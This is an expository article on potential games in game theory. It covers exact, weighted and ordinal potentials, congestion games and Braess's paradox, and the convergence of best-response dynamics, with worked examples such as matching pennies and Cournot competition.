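# Potential Games and Polymatrix Games: Equilibria and the Convergence of Best-Response Dynamics

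## Games, equilibria and best-response dynamics

In a potential game, a single function of all players' choices captures each player's incentive to change strategy. In a polymatrix game, each player's payoff is the sum of their payoffs from two-player games with the others. Interest in both comes largely from the question of whether players eventually stop switching strategies if, one at a time, they keep moving to whichever is best for them at the moment. They always stop in potential games with finitely many strategies, but may not in polymatrix games.

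### Players, strategies and payoffs

A finite game has finitely many players, each with a finite set of strategies. A profile is a choice of one strategy per player. Each profile gives every player a numerical payoff, and players prefer higher payoffs. A two-player game can be written as a table in which one player picks the row, the other picks the column, and each cell lists both payoffs, the row player's first. For larger games, the usual notation is $s$ for a profile, $s_i$ for player $i$'s strategy in it, $s_{-i}$ for everyone else's strategies, and $u_i(s)$ for player $i$'s payoff.

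A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff available while the others keep their current choices. If every player is already using a best response, the profile is a pure equilibrium. In symbols, $s$ is a pure equilibrium when

$$u_i(s_i, s_{-i}) \ge u_i(s_i', s_{-i})$$

for every player $i$ and every alternative strategy $s_i'$. The condition covers only changes that one player makes alone, so an equilibrium can be bad for everybody. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, to which Serna (2026), in *Games with pure equilibria*, gives these payoffs: two suspects who both keep quiet get 2 each, two who inform on each other get 1 each, and a lone informer gets 3 while the quiet one gets 0. Informing pays 1 more than silence whatever the other suspect does. Both therefore inform, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 2.

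Best-response dynamics is a procedure for playing such a game over time. It starts from any profile. At each step, one player who is not using a best response switches to one while the others keep their strategies, and the process stops when every player is using a best response. Each player responds to what the others are doing now and ignores what they might do next. The idea goes back at least to Antoine Augustin Cournot, who used it in 1838 to study rival firms adjusting their output. Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, regard it as arguably the most natural way for several agents to play a game repeatedly.

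An improvement path is a sequence of profiles in which one player changes strategy at each step and gains by it, though not necessarily by as much as possible. Every run of best-response dynamics is an improvement path. The converse fails once a player has three strategies, because moving from the worst to the middle one is an improvement but not a best response. Course notes from the University of Texas at Arlington (UTA) use the name "best-response dynamics" even when players may make any beneficial change, so results stated under that name do not always concern the same procedure.

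We also assume that a player whose current strategy is a best response keeps it, even if another strategy would do equally well.

### A game where play stops

Ana and Ben each choose between two messaging apps, A and B. They can talk only if they choose the same one, and both think A is the better app.

| | Ben: A | Ben: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana: A** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Ana: B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

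This is a coordination game. Suppose Ana starts on A and Ben on B, so both get 0. If Ana revises first, she switches to B because that raises her payoff from 0 to 1. Neither player can then gain by switching alone, which would give them 0, so play stops at (B, B) after one move. If Ben revises first instead, he switches to A, and play stops at (A, A), where both get 2.

These two profiles are the only pure equilibria. Best-response dynamics always reaches one of them in at most one move. Which one it reaches depends on who moves first, and if Ana does, they are stuck with the app they both like less.

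### A game where play never stops

In matching pennies each player shows one side of a coin. Ana wins if the two sides match, and Ben wins if they differ.

| | Ben: heads | Ben: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana: heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Ana: tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Both coins start on heads. Ana is winning and has no reason to move, but Ben gains 2 by turning his coin to tails. The coins now differ, so Ana gains 2 by turning hers to tails as well. They match again, so Ben turns his back to heads, and then Ana does the same. After these four moves both coins show heads again, and the same four moves repeat.

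Changing the order of play does not break the cycle. In every profile exactly one player is losing, and only that player gains by moving, so no profile is a pure equilibrium and each has a single possible successor. Each of the four moves raised the mover's payoff by 2, for a total of 8 around the circuit, yet both players finished with the payoffs they started with.

### Mixed equilibria and Nash's theorem

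Matching pennies does have an equilibrium if players may randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's strategies, and players compare mixed strategies by expected payoff. In a mixed equilibrium, each player has a mixed strategy and none can raise their expected payoff by changing theirs alone. A pure equilibrium is the special case where each player puts all the probability on one strategy. If Ben shows heads half the time, Ana expects 0 from heads and 0 from tails, so any mixed strategy is a best response for her, including showing heads half the time. The same holds for Ben if Ana shows heads half the time, so these strategies form an equilibrium. There is no other equilibrium. For example, if Ben favoured heads even slightly, Ana's only best response would be to show heads every time, and Ben's only best response to that would be to show tails every time.

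The coordination game has a mixed equilibrium as well as its two pure ones. In it, each player chooses A with probability 1/3, which makes the other indifferent between the apps, and each has an expected payoff of only 2/3. Best-response dynamics as defined above never reaches this equilibrium because players do not randomise.

Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every finite game has a mixed equilibrium. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, gave a more elementary proof, whose construction closely resembles a procedure that players could use.

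Take any profile of mixed strategies. For each player and each pure strategy $a$, let $g_a$ be the amount that the player would gain by switching to $a$ outright, or zero if the switch would bring no gain. Then shift probability towards the strategies with gains, by replacing the probability $x_a$ of each strategy with

$$x_a' = \frac{x_a + g_a}{1 + \sum_b g_b}.$$

This rule is a continuous map from profiles to profiles, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one profile unchanged. At such a profile every gain must be zero. Among the strategies a player actually uses, at least one does no better than the player's average, so its $g_a$ is zero. If any other strategy had a positive gain, the denominator would exceed 1 and the rule would lower the first strategy's probability, changing the profile. Since every gain is zero, the profile is an equilibrium.

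Two limits of the theorem matter for everything that follows. First, it guarantees an equilibrium only in mixed strategies, and matching pennies has no pure equilibrium. Second, it gives no method for reaching an equilibrium. Brouwer's theorem establishes that Nash's rule has a fixed point, but repeating the rule need not lead there, and in matching pennies it leads away. Suppose Ana shows heads with probability 0.55 and Ben with probability 0.5, near the equilibrium. After three rounds of the rule, with both players updating simultaneously, Ana is at about 0.43 and Ben at about 0.42, more than twice as far from the equilibrium as they began. Close to the equilibrium, each round multiplies the distance by roughly $\sqrt{2}$.

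*What preferences can—and cannot—predict in multi-agent online learning* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) points to several impossibility results for uncoupled dynamics, in which a player's adjustments do not depend on the other players' payoffs. No uncoupled rule converges to equilibrium in all games, so convergence must depend at least partly on the game itself.

An approximate equilibrium is a profile in which no player can gain more than a stated small amount, usually written $\varepsilon$, by changing strategy alone. The starting point just described is an approximate equilibrium with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, because Ben could gain 0.1 by always showing tails and Ana could gain nothing. In every pure profile of matching pennies, some player can gain 2 by switching.

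### Profiles as points, moves as arrows

The difference between the two games is easy to see in a graph with one point for each profile. When two profiles differ in a single player's strategy, an arrow runs from one to the other if that player gains by the change. Biggar and Shames (2025), in *Preference graphs*, call this the preference graph and show how to read many ideas in game theory from it. An improvement path is a walk along the arrows, and a pure equilibrium is a point with no outgoing arrow.

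In the coordination game all four arrows lead into (A, A) or (B, B). In matching pennies the arrows run round the square:

(heads, heads) → (heads, tails) → (tails, tails) → (tails, heads) → (heads, heads)

Any two-player game with two strategies each and no ties gives such a square, with an arrow along each side. The arrows can be drawn in sixteen ways, but Biggar and Shames count only four patterns up to renaming players and strategies. Besides the two above, there is the prisoner's dilemma pattern, where each player has a strategy that is better whatever the other does, and a pattern where only one player has such a strategy and the other's better strategy depends on the first player's choice. Only matching pennies has a loop, and it accounts for two of the sixteen drawings.

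When the mover is indifferent between two profiles, Biggar and Shames, like Abbadi and colleagues, draw arrows in both directions between them. Here, an arrow always means a strict gain for the mover, so the statement about pure equilibria holds without exceptions.

If the arrows of a finite game contain no loop, every improvement path ends at a pure equilibrium. A path that never ended would have to revisit some profile, since there are finitely many, and the stretch between the two visits would be a loop. A path can end only at a profile with no outgoing arrow, which is a pure equilibrium. A finite game without loops therefore has at least one pure equilibrium. The argument does not show that play reaches one quickly, because it only rules out visiting the same profile twice, and a game with 30 players and two strategies each has over a billion profiles.

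If there is a loop, some improvement path never ends, but a pure equilibrium may still exist elsewhere. Whether play reaches it can depend on the order of moves. Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games*, give an example with three players who have two strategies each, numbered 1 and 2. The only pure equilibrium is the profile (1, 2, 1). Play starts at (1, 1, 1), and the players take turns in the fixed order 1, 2, 3. Player 1 moves to strategy 2 and never leaves it, while players 2 and 3 cycle through four profiles. From one of these, (2, 2, 1), player 1 could move to the equilibrium, but it is always player 3's turn when play reaches that profile, and player 3 switches strategy. If the next player is instead chosen at random, player 1 eventually gets a turn at (2, 2, 1) and moves to the equilibrium,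 where play stops.

Best responses can also loop in games where one player's win is not the other's loss. Lloyd Shapley published an example in 1964 in which two players each choose one of three strategies, arranged in a ring. If they choose the same one, both get 0. If they differ, the player who is one step ahead on the ring gets 2 and the other gets 1. The player with 1 can always jump one step ahead of the opponent, and then the opponent does the same, so best responses run round a loop of six profiles. From the three remaining profiles, where the choices coincide, any improving move leads straight into the loop. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal probabilities, which gives each an expected payoff of 1, less than the 1.5 each averages going round the loop. Shapley used the game to prove that fictitious play, in which players respond to the whole record of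 past choices instead of the latest one, need not converge either. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) describes the result as overturning a widely held belief that learning was the natural justification for equilibrium play.

To guarantee that best-response dynamics stops, wherever it starts and whoever moves next, we therefore have to rule out loops of best responses. A potential does this because it is a single function that rises with every improving move, so it cannot return to its old value when a loop closes. Another question is whether it also helps if each player's payoff is the sum of the results of separate two-player games against the others.

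## Exact potential games

An exact potential is a function $P$ on profiles that changes by exactly the mover's gain whenever one player changes strategy. In symbols,

$$P(s_i', s_{-i}) - P(s_i, s_{-i}) = u_i(s_i', s_{-i}) - u_i(s_i, s_{-i})$$

for every player $i$, every two strategies $s_i$ and $s_i'$ of that player, and every choice $s_{-i}$ by the others. A game that has such a function is an exact potential game. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley set out the definition and most of the basic theory in *Potential Games* (1996).

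One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma with larger stakes than Serna's. Each cell below lists the two payoffs and then the potential.

| | Second: inform | Second: keep quiet |
|---|---|---|
| **First: inform** | 1, 1 (P = 4) | 9, 0 (P = 3) |
| **First: keep quiet** | 0, 9 (P = 3) | 6, 6 (P = 0) |

If the second suspect informs and the first switches from silence to informing, the first suspect's payoff rises from 0 to 1 and the potential rises from 3 to 4. If the second keeps quiet, the same switch raises the first suspect's payoff from 6 to 9 and the potential from 0 to 3. The game is symmetric, so the same two checks cover the second suspect. In Serna's version, informing always gives a payoff 1 higher than silence. Apt points out, in lecture slides also called *Potential Games*, that the potential in that version equals the number of informers.

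### What a potential guarantees

Suppose $P$ reaches its maximum at a profile $s$. If one player changes strategy, $P$ cannot rise, and neither can that player's payoff, because it changes by the same amount as $P$. So $s$ is a pure equilibrium. A finite game has finitely many profiles, so $P$ has a maximum, and every finite exact potential game has at least one pure equilibrium.

A profile is a pure equilibrium exactly when no single player's change raises $P$, so there may be other equilibria where $P$ is well below its maximum. In the messaging game Ana and Ben always get the same payoff, so that payoff is itself a potential, with value 2 at (A, A), 1 at (B, B) and 0 elsewhere. Getting from (B, B) to (A, A) takes two changes, and the first lowers the potential. Best-response dynamics can therefore stop at either equilibrium, though some theorists predict that players will end up at the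 profile with the highest potential.

In a finite exact potential game, each step of an improvement path raises $P$ by the mover's gain, so the path cannot loop and must end at a pure equilibrium. Monderer and Shapley call this the finite improvement property.

The potential is also unique up to an additive constant. Let $P$ and $Q$ be exact potentials of the same game, and pick any two profiles $z$ and $s$. Start at $z$ and let player 1 switch to their strategy in $s$, then player 2, and so on until the profile is $s$. Each switch changes both $P$ and $Q$ by the change in that player's payoff. Hence $P(s) - P(z) = Q(s) - Q(z)$, and since this holds for every $s$, $P - Q$ is constant.

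The walk in this proof also gives a way to compute the potential. In the prisoner's dilemma, set $P = 0$ where both suspects keep quiet. The first suspect informs and gains 3, then the second informs and gains 1, so $P = 4$ where both inform.

### Common interest plus a term the player cannot influence

Let $d_i$ be the difference $u_i - P$. When player $i$ changes strategy, $u_i$ and $P$ change by the same amount, so $d_i$ stays put. It depends only on what the others do, and

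$$u_i(s) = P(s) + d_i(s_{-i}).$$

Conversely, any game with payoffs of this form has $P$ as an exact potential, because $d_i$ cancels whenever player $i$ compares two strategies. An exact potential game is therefore a common-interest game, in which every player receives $P$, plus a term for each player that depends only on the other players' strategies. *Congestion models and weighted Bayesian potential games* calls these two parts the "coordination game" and the "dummy game".

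In Monderer and Shapley's prisoner's dilemma, $d_i$ is 6 if the other suspect keeps quiet and −3 if the other informs. A suspect who keeps quiet therefore adds 9 to the other's payoff through this term and nothing to their own. The suspects' incentives come only from the common-interest part, which favours informing because it is 4 if both inform, 3 if one does and 0 if neither does.

The potential is therefore generally not total welfare. In this game, it is highest when both players inform, where their payoffs sum to 2, and lowest when both keep quiet, where their payoffs sum to 12. So players can raise the potential with every move and all end up worse off.

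The formula also shows how rare exact potentials are. Specifying a game with $n$ players and $m$ strategies each takes $n m^n$ numbers. An exact potential game takes $m^n$ numbers for $P$ and $m^{n-1}$ for each $d_i$, less one, since adding a constant to $P$ and subtracting it from every $d_i$ leaves the payoffs unchanged. Sandholm (2009), in *Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games*, gives this count and credits it to Monderer and Shapley. With two players and two strategies, exact potential games fill 7 of the 8 dimensions, so they are the games that satisfy a single equation. With three players and ten strategies, they fill 1,299 of 3,000. In both cases, a game with payoffs drawn at random from a continuous distribution has zero probability of having an exact potential.

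### Mixed strategies

The potential extends to mixed strategies through expected values. When players randomise independently, the formula above implies that player $i$'s expected payoff is the expected potential plus the expected value of $d_i$. The expected value of $d_i$ depends only on the other players' mixed strategies, so if only player $i$ changes mixed strategy, the expected potential changes by exactly player $i$'s expected gain. A mixed profile is therefore an equilibrium exactly when no player can raise the expected potential by changing only their own strategy.

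A mixed equilibrium need not be a local maximum of the expected potential. If Ana chooses app A with probability $p$ and Ben with probability $q$, the expected potential is $2pq + (1-p)(1-q)$. At the mixed equilibrium, $p = q = 1/3$, it equals 2/3 and stays there if only Ana changes her probability. But it rises to 0.68 if both raise their probability to 0.4, and to 0.67 if both lower it to 0.3. The equilibrium is a saddle point. The expected potential is a weighted average of its values at pure profiles, so no mixed profile has a higher expected potential than the best pure profile.

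### The four-step test

The definition does not provide a test for whether a given game has an exact potential, but it implies a necessary condition. Around any loop of single-player changes, improving or not, the movers' gains must sum to zero, with losses counted as negative, because the sum equals the total change in $P$ around the loop.

Monderer and Shapley proved that it is enough to check loops of four steps. Player $i$ moves from $a$ to $a'$, player $j$ moves from $b$ to $b'$, then $i$ moves back and $j$ moves back, while everyone else stays put. With the other players' strategies left out of the notation, the condition is

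$$[u_i(a',b) - u_i(a,b)] + [u_j(a',b') - u_j(a',b)] + [u_i(a,b') - u_i(a',b')] + [u_j(a,b) - u_j(a,b')] = 0$$

for every two players, every two strategies of each, and every choice by the others.

Matching pennies has no exact potential, since the gains around its loop add up to 8. Apt gives a less obvious example, a variant of Serna's prisoner's dilemma in which the second suspect gets 2 instead of 1 when both inform. Both suspects start out silent. The first informs and gains 1, the second informs and gains 2, the first goes back to silence and loses 1, and the second does too, also losing 1. The sum is 1, so this game has no exact potential either. Both suspects still prefer to inform whatever the other does, so best-response dynamics still stops. The game does have a weaker kind of potential, which matches only the direction of each gain.

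The proof that four-step loops suffice uses a rearranged form of the condition, in which the gains from $i$ moving from $a$ to $a'$ and $j$ moving from $b$ to $b'$ have the same sum whoever goes first. *Existence of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Finite Noncooperative Games* (Luckraz, 2026) bases a proof on swapping neighbouring moves in this way. One such argument fixes a starting profile $z$ and, for each profile $s$, defines $P(s)$ as the sum of the movers' gains when the players switch from $z$ to $s$ in the order 1, 2, …, $n$. We then have to show that when player $i$ switches from $s_i$ to $s_i'$, $P$ changes by $i$'s gain.

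1. Walk from $z$ to $s$ in the standard order, then add $i$'s switch from $s_i$ to $s_i'$ as a last step. The gains along this longer walk add up to $P(s)$ plus $i$'s gain.
2. Swap the last step with the one before it, which belongs to player $n$. By the four-step condition the sum does not change. Keep swapping the switch forward until it comes directly after $i$'s own earlier move from $z_i$ to $s_i$.
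3. Player $i$ now moves twice in a row while nobody else moves in between, so the two gains add up to the gain from going straight from $z_i$ to $s_i'$. Replace the two moves by that one.
4. What remains is the standard walk from $z$ to $(s_i', s_{-i})$, and its gains add up to $P(s_i', s_{-i})$ by definition. So $P(s_i', s_{-i})$ equals $P(s)$ plus $i$'s gain.

Loops of fewer than four steps cannot show whether a game has an exact potential. Each player who moves in a loop must return to their original strategy, which takes at least two steps, so only one player moves in a loop of two or three steps, and that player's gains sum to zero in any game.

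The condition involves at most two players at a time. A finite game therefore has an exact potential if and only if every two-player game obtained by fixing the other players' strategies has one (Liu and Zhu, 2015, *On Potential Equations of Finite Games*).

### Cheaper tests

Checking every four-step loop is slow. When two players have ten strategies each, there are 45 pairs of strategies per player and so 2,025 loops. Hino (2011) showed that it is enough to check loops between neighbouring strategies, with each player's strategies numbered in any order. In a table of the game, these are the 81 loops around squares of four neighbouring cells.

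The sum of the movers' payoff changes around any larger rectangle equals the total of the sums around the small squares inside it. Neighbouring squares share an edge, and their loops run along it in opposite directions, so the mover's payoff changes on that edge cancel and only the outer boundary is left. If the sum around every small square is zero, then the sum around every rectangle is also zero.

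Sandholm's test uses whole payoff tables instead. For two players, it subtracts from every entry in each player's table the average of its row and the average of its column, then adds the average of the whole table. The game has an exact potential if and only if the two resulting tables are identical. The averaging removes every part of a payoff that depends on one player's strategy alone, including $d_i$, and leaves the part of $P$ that depends on both strategies jointly. In Monderer and Shapley's prisoner's dilemma, both resulting tables have −0.5 where the suspects make the same choice and 0.5 where they differ. In matching pennies all the averages are zero, so the tables do not change, and Ben's is the negative of Ana's.

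With more players, either test has to cover every pair of players and every choice by the rest. For three players with ten strategies each, that means 2,430 equations, compared with 60,750 for the full four-step test. Some of the 2,430 are redundant, because 1,701 independent equations are enough to identify exact potential games. Sandholm describes a procedure that checks only 1,701. It builds a candidate potential by walking through the profiles, then verifies the gains that the walk did not use, which requires storing all 1,000 values of the candidate. Liu and Zhu derive a smallest set of equations directly from the payoffs. In practice, Sandholm recommends Hino's test over the averaging test because it needs less storage and setup.

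### Continuous strategies

Firms choosing output levels or prices have a continuum of strategies. Suppose each player's strategy is a number in an interval and the payoffs are twice continuously differentiable. Then, as Yildiz (2024), in *Potential Games*, sets out, the game has an exact potential if and only if

$$\frac{\partial^2 u_i}{\partial s_i \, \partial s_j} = \frac{\partial^2 u_j}{\partial s_i \, \partial s_j}$$

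for every two players. An exact potential satisfies $\partial P/\partial s_i = \partial u_i/\partial s_i$ for each $i$, and the order of differentiation does not matter, so the equality is necessary. For the other direction, consider a four-step loop around a tiny rectangle with sides $h$ and $k$. The movers' gains add up to roughly $hk$ times the difference between the two cross-derivatives. If that difference is zero everywhere, tiling a larger rectangle with tiny ones gives zero for it as well. Luckraz accordingly calls the four-step condition the discrete analogue of equal mixed partial derivatives.

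In Cournot competition, firm $i$ produces $q_i$, and the market price $p(Q)$ depends on total output $Q$. With a constant unit cost, the cross-derivative of firm $i$'s profit with respect to its own output and a rival's is $p'(Q) + q_i\,p''(Q)$. An exact potential requires the two firms' cross-derivatives to be equal. If the firms' outputs differ, this holds only if $p''(Q) = 0$. Yildiz concludes that the game has an exact potential only when demand is linear.

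Take two firms, a price of $10 - Q$ and a cost of 1 per unit. The potential is

$$P(q_1, q_2) = 9q_1 + 9q_2 - q_1^2 - q_2^2 - q_1 q_2,$$

and its maximum is at $q_1 = q_2 = 3$, where each firm earns 9. They would earn 10.125 each if they produced 2.25 apiece, so here too the potential is highest somewhere other than the players' joint optimum. The finiteness argument also no longer applies. If both firms start at zero and take turns, firm 1 produces 4.5, firm 2 produces 2.25, firm 1 cuts back to 3.375, and so on. Each response lands half as far from 3 as the output it responds to, so play converges to the equilibrium without ever reaching it.

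### Congestion games

The best-known exact potential games are congestion games, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in *A Class of Games Possessing Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibria* (1973), more than twenty years before Monderer and Shapley's paper. Players share a set of resources, such as road segments. A strategy is a set of these resources, such as the segments of one route, and the available sets may differ between players. Each resource $e$ has a cost $c_e(k)$ that depends only on the number $k$ of its users, and a player's cost is the sum of the costs of the resources in their set.

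Since players want lower costs, the natural potential is one that falls with every improving move. Rosenthal's is

$$\Phi(s) = \sum_e \sum_{k=1}^{n_e(s)} c_e(k),$$

where $n_e(s)$ is the number of players using $e$. It is the sum of what the users would pay if they arrived at each resource one after another and each paid the cost at the moment of arrival. To check it, let one player switch. On a resource that the player leaves, with $k$ users before the switch, the last term $c_e(k)$ drops out of the sum, and that is what the player was paying there. On a resource that the player joins, a new term $c_e(k+1)$ appears, and that is what the player now pays. Nothing changes on the other resources. So $\Phi$ changes by exactly the change in the mover's cost, and $-\Phi$ is an exact potential in the original sense.

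Apt illustrates this with five drivers who choose among three roads from Katowice to Gliwice. The delay on each road depends on how many drivers take it.

| Road | One driver | Two drivers | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Middle | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Right | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Suppose one driver starts on the left road and two start on each of the others. Rosenthal's potential is 1 for the left road, 1 + 4 for the middle and 1 + 5 for the right, for a total of 12. A driver on the right road has a delay of 5 and switches to the left road, where the delay becomes 2. The potential also drops by 3, to 9. A driver on the middle road then switches to the left road, reducing their delay from 4 to 3 and the potential to 8. Now no driver can reduce their delay by switching, because the three on the left would face 4 or 5 elsewhere and the other two already have the lowest possible delay.

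The drivers' total delay fell from 19 to 13 and then to 11, so here the potential and the total moved in the same direction, though by different amounts. They can also move in opposite directions. Apt considers a choice between a road whose delay always equals the number of drivers in the game and a road whose delay equals the number of drivers on it. If ten drivers split evenly, the total delay is 50 + 25 = 75, the lowest possible. A driver who switches from the first road to the second cuts their own delay from 10 to 6, so the potential falls by 4. But the delay of each of the five drivers already on the second road rises by 1, so the total rises to 76. More drivers switch until nine are on the second road and the total is 91.

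Braess's paradox is a sharper case, and Apt works through a version with 4,000 drivers. Two routes lead from A to B. Each has one stretch that takes $T/100$ minutes when $T$ drivers use it and another that always takes 45 minutes. In equilibrium the drivers split evenly and everyone travels for 65 minutes. Suppose an instant link is then added that lets drivers combine the two variable stretches. Each of these takes at most 40 minutes, less than the fixed 45, so every driver does better to use both, whatever the others do. As the drivers switch, Rosenthal's potential falls from 220,020 to 160,040, but everyone's travel time rises to 80 minutes.

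### Every finite exact potential game is a congestion game

Rosenthal showed that congestion games have exact potentials. Monderer and Shapley proved the converse, that every finite exact potential game is isomorphic to a congestion game. Two games are isomorphic if renaming the players and strategies of one turns it into the other without changing any payoffs. Voorneveld, Borm and colleagues later gave an easier proof in *Congestion Games and Potentials Reconsidered*.

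The split of payoffs into $P$ and $d_i$ shows how to build the congestion game. The construction is simpler if resources give their users payoffs instead of costs. For each profile $t$, create a resource that each player uses exactly when they play their strategy in $t$. All $n$ players use it only when the current profile is $t$, so let it give each user $P(t)$ when it has $n$ users and nothing otherwise. In every profile, each player then receives exactly the potential from these resources.

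The terms $d_i$ come from a second set of resources. For each player $i$ and each combination $t_{-i}$ of the others' strategies, there is a resource that $i$ always uses. Any other player uses it only when their strategy differs from the one they have in $t_{-i}$, so $i$ is the sole user exactly when the others play $t_{-i}$. The resource gives a payoff of $d_i(t_{-i})$ to a sole user and nothing otherwise. Player $i$ therefore receives $P(s) + d_i(s_{-i}) = u_i(s)$ in total from the two sets of resources.

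Monderer and Shapley's prisoner's dilemma becomes a congestion game with eight resources. When both suspects inform, each gets 4 from the resource for that profile and −3 as the sole user of one resource of the second kind, for a total of 1. The construction is artificial, since a resource of the first kind gives a payoff only when every player uses it. Resource costs can also be negative and can fall as the number of users grows.

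Milchtaich (2013), in *Representation of Finite Games as Network Congestion Games*, proved that every finite exact potential game is isomorphic to a game in which players choose routes through a network from a common origin to a common destination, with costs that never fall as traffic grows. Some costs may be negative, and some edges may be open to only one player.

Milchtaich also found that every finite game is isomorphic to some route-choice game if players can add different amounts of traffic, as a truck and a motorcycle do, or if they add equal traffic but may have different costs on the same road. Route-choice games of either kind can therefore lack a pure equilibrium. Matching pennies, for example, can be represented as either kind, and best-response dynamics then never converge.

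## Weaker kinds of potential and what each guarantees

Few games have an exact potential, because it must change by exactly as much as the moving player's payoff. Proving that play stops requires only a function that rises whenever a player makes an improving move, so theorists have defined several weaker conditions. In a finite game, each guarantees a pure equilibrium, but they differ in which sequences of moves must reach one.

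| Condition | What it requires | What must end in a finite game |
|---|---|---|
| Exact potential | $P$ changes by the mover's gain | Every improvement path |
| Weighted potential | $P$ changes by the mover's gain divided by that player's own positive weight | Every improvement path |
| Ordinal potential | $P$ rises when the mover gains, falls when the mover loses and otherwise stays the same | Every improvement path |
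| Generalised ordinal potential | $P$ rises when the mover gains | Every improvement path |
| Best-response potential | For any choice by the others, a player's best responses are exactly the strategies that maximise $P$ | Every best-response path |
| Weak acyclicity | From every profile, some improvement path leads to a pure equilibrium | Some improvement path from each profile |

The first four conditions form a chain, in which each implies the next but is not implied by it. An ordinal potential is also a best-response potential, but a generalised ordinal potential need not be. Any of the other five conditions makes a finite game weakly acyclic.

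### Weighted potentials

If we triple Ben's payoffs in the messaging game, (A, A) gives Ana 2 and Ben 6, and (B, B) gives Ana 1 and Ben 3. Starting from (A, A), with Ana moving first, the gains around the four-step loop are −2, 3, −1 and 6. They add up to 6 rather than 0, so the game no longer has an exact potential. Ana's payoff is still a weighted potential, with weight 1 for her and 3 for Ben.

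In a weighted potential game, the argument that split exact potential games into two parts gives $u_i(s) = w_i P(s) + d_i(s_{-i})$, where $w_i > 0$ is player $i$'s weight. Each weight sets the units of that player's payoffs. *Best Response Equivalence* calls two games von Neumann–Morgenstern equivalent when each player's payoff in one game is a positive multiple of their payoff in the other, plus a term that depends only on the other players' strategies. A weighted potential game is therefore equivalent, in this sense, to a game where all players receive $P$. The formula also holds for expected payoffs, so the results on mixed strategies in exact potential games carry over. In a polymatrix game, the difficulty is finding one weight per player that works against every opponent.

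### Ordinal potentials

Monderer and Shapley's example is Cournot competition with any demand curve. With $n$ firms that all produce positive amounts, a price $F(Q)$ and a unit cost $c$, the potential is

$$P = q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n \,(F(Q) - c).$$

This is firm $i$'s profit, $q_i(F(Q) - c)$, multiplied by the outputs of all the other firms. That multiplier is positive and does not change when firm $i$ moves, so $P$ rises exactly when firm $i$'s profit rises. Every firm must produce a positive quantity, because if a rival produced nothing, $P$ would be zero whatever firm $i$ did.

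For example, two firms might face a price of $21 - Q^2$ and a unit cost of 1. If the rival produces 1, firm 1 raises its profit from 16 to 22 by increasing its output from 1 to 2, and the potential $P$ also rises from 16 to 22. If the rival produces 2, the same change lowers firm 1's profit from 11 to 8 and $P$ from 22 to 16. $P$ changes by the same amount as profit in the first case but by twice as much in the second, so no fixed weight relates the two changes.

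No other function is a weighted potential of this game either. Ewerhart (2017), in *Ordinal Potentials in Smooth Games*, gives the weighted version of the cross-derivative test, which requires that multiplying each player's cross-derivative by a positive constant for that player makes them equal at every profile. Here firm $i$'s cross-derivative is $-2Q - 2q_i$. When both firms produce 1, both cross-derivatives are −6, so the constants would have to be equal. When the firms produce 1 and 2, the cross-derivatives are −8 and −10, and multiplying them by equal constants leaves them unequal.

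An ordinal potential may fail when players randomise. It ranks a player's pure strategies but does not measure the payoff differences between them, and expected payoffs depend on the size of those differences. In the next game, Ana has a third option, C, and each cell lists the two payoffs and an ordinal potential.

| | Ben: A | Ben: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana: A** | 3, 3 (P = 2) | 0, 0 (P = 0) |
| **Ana: C** | 2, 0 (P = 1) | 1, 1 (P = 2) |
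| **Ana: B** | 0, 0 (P = 0) | 3, 1 (P = 3) |

With pure strategies, every improvement path ends at (A, A) or (B, B). If Ana can also toss a fair coin to choose between A and B, improvement paths can cycle. One cycle starts with Ana tossing the coin and Ben playing A. Ana expects 1.5, so she switches to C, which gives her 2. Ben now gets 0, so he switches to B and gets 1. This lowers Ana's payoff to 1, so she returns to the coin and expects 1.5. Ben now expects 0.5 from B and 1.5 from A, so he returns to A, completing the cycle. Even a generalised ordinal potential would have to rise at all four moves, which is impossible in a cycle, so the game with randomisation has none. Ana's two moves are improvements but not best responses, since she would get 3 by matching Ben's choice.

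### Generalised ordinal potentials

A generalised ordinal potential may rise, fall or stay the same when a player's move leaves their own payoff unchanged. Monderer and Shapley gave a two-by-two game that has a generalised ordinal potential but no ordinal potential.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |

From (Top, Left), the row player gains by moving to Bottom, the column player then gains by moving to Right, and the row player gains by moving back to Top. Play stops at (Top, Right), because the column player gets 0 from either column there. No other improving moves exist, so the game has the finite improvement property.

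An ordinal potential would have to rise at each of the three moves, so it would be higher at (Top, Right) than at (Top, Left). But the column player is indifferent between these two profiles, so the potential would also have to take the same value at both. Hence there is no ordinal potential. Assigning the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the profiles along the path gives a generalised ordinal potential.

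A finite game has the finite improvement property exactly when it has a generalised ordinal potential. If it has one, every improvement path ends for the same reason as with an exact potential. For the converse, suppose every improvement path ends, so the game has no loop of improving moves. In a 1996 paper on congestion games, Milchtaich defined a potential $P$, where $P(s)$ is the number of profiles from which some improvement path leads to $s$, including $s$ itself. If a player gains by moving from $s$ to $t$, every profile counted in $P(s)$ is also counted in $P(t)$. The profile $t$ is counted in $P(t)$ but not in $P(s)$, because an improvement path from $t$ to $s$ would complete a loop, so $P(t) > P(s)$.

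1. Any improvement path to $s$ continues to $t$ by this move, so every profile that counts towards $P(s)$ also counts towards $P(t)$.
2. The profile $t$ counts towards $P(t)$ but not towards $P(s)$, because an improvement path from $t$ to $s$ followed by this move would be a loop.

So $P(t)$ is at least $P(s) + 1$, and $P$ is a generalised ordinal potential. In the four-cell game, the count takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 4. Milchtaich (2026), in *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games*, instead uses the negative of the length of the longest improvement path that starts at $s$. This function is zero at a pure equilibrium and negative everywhere else.

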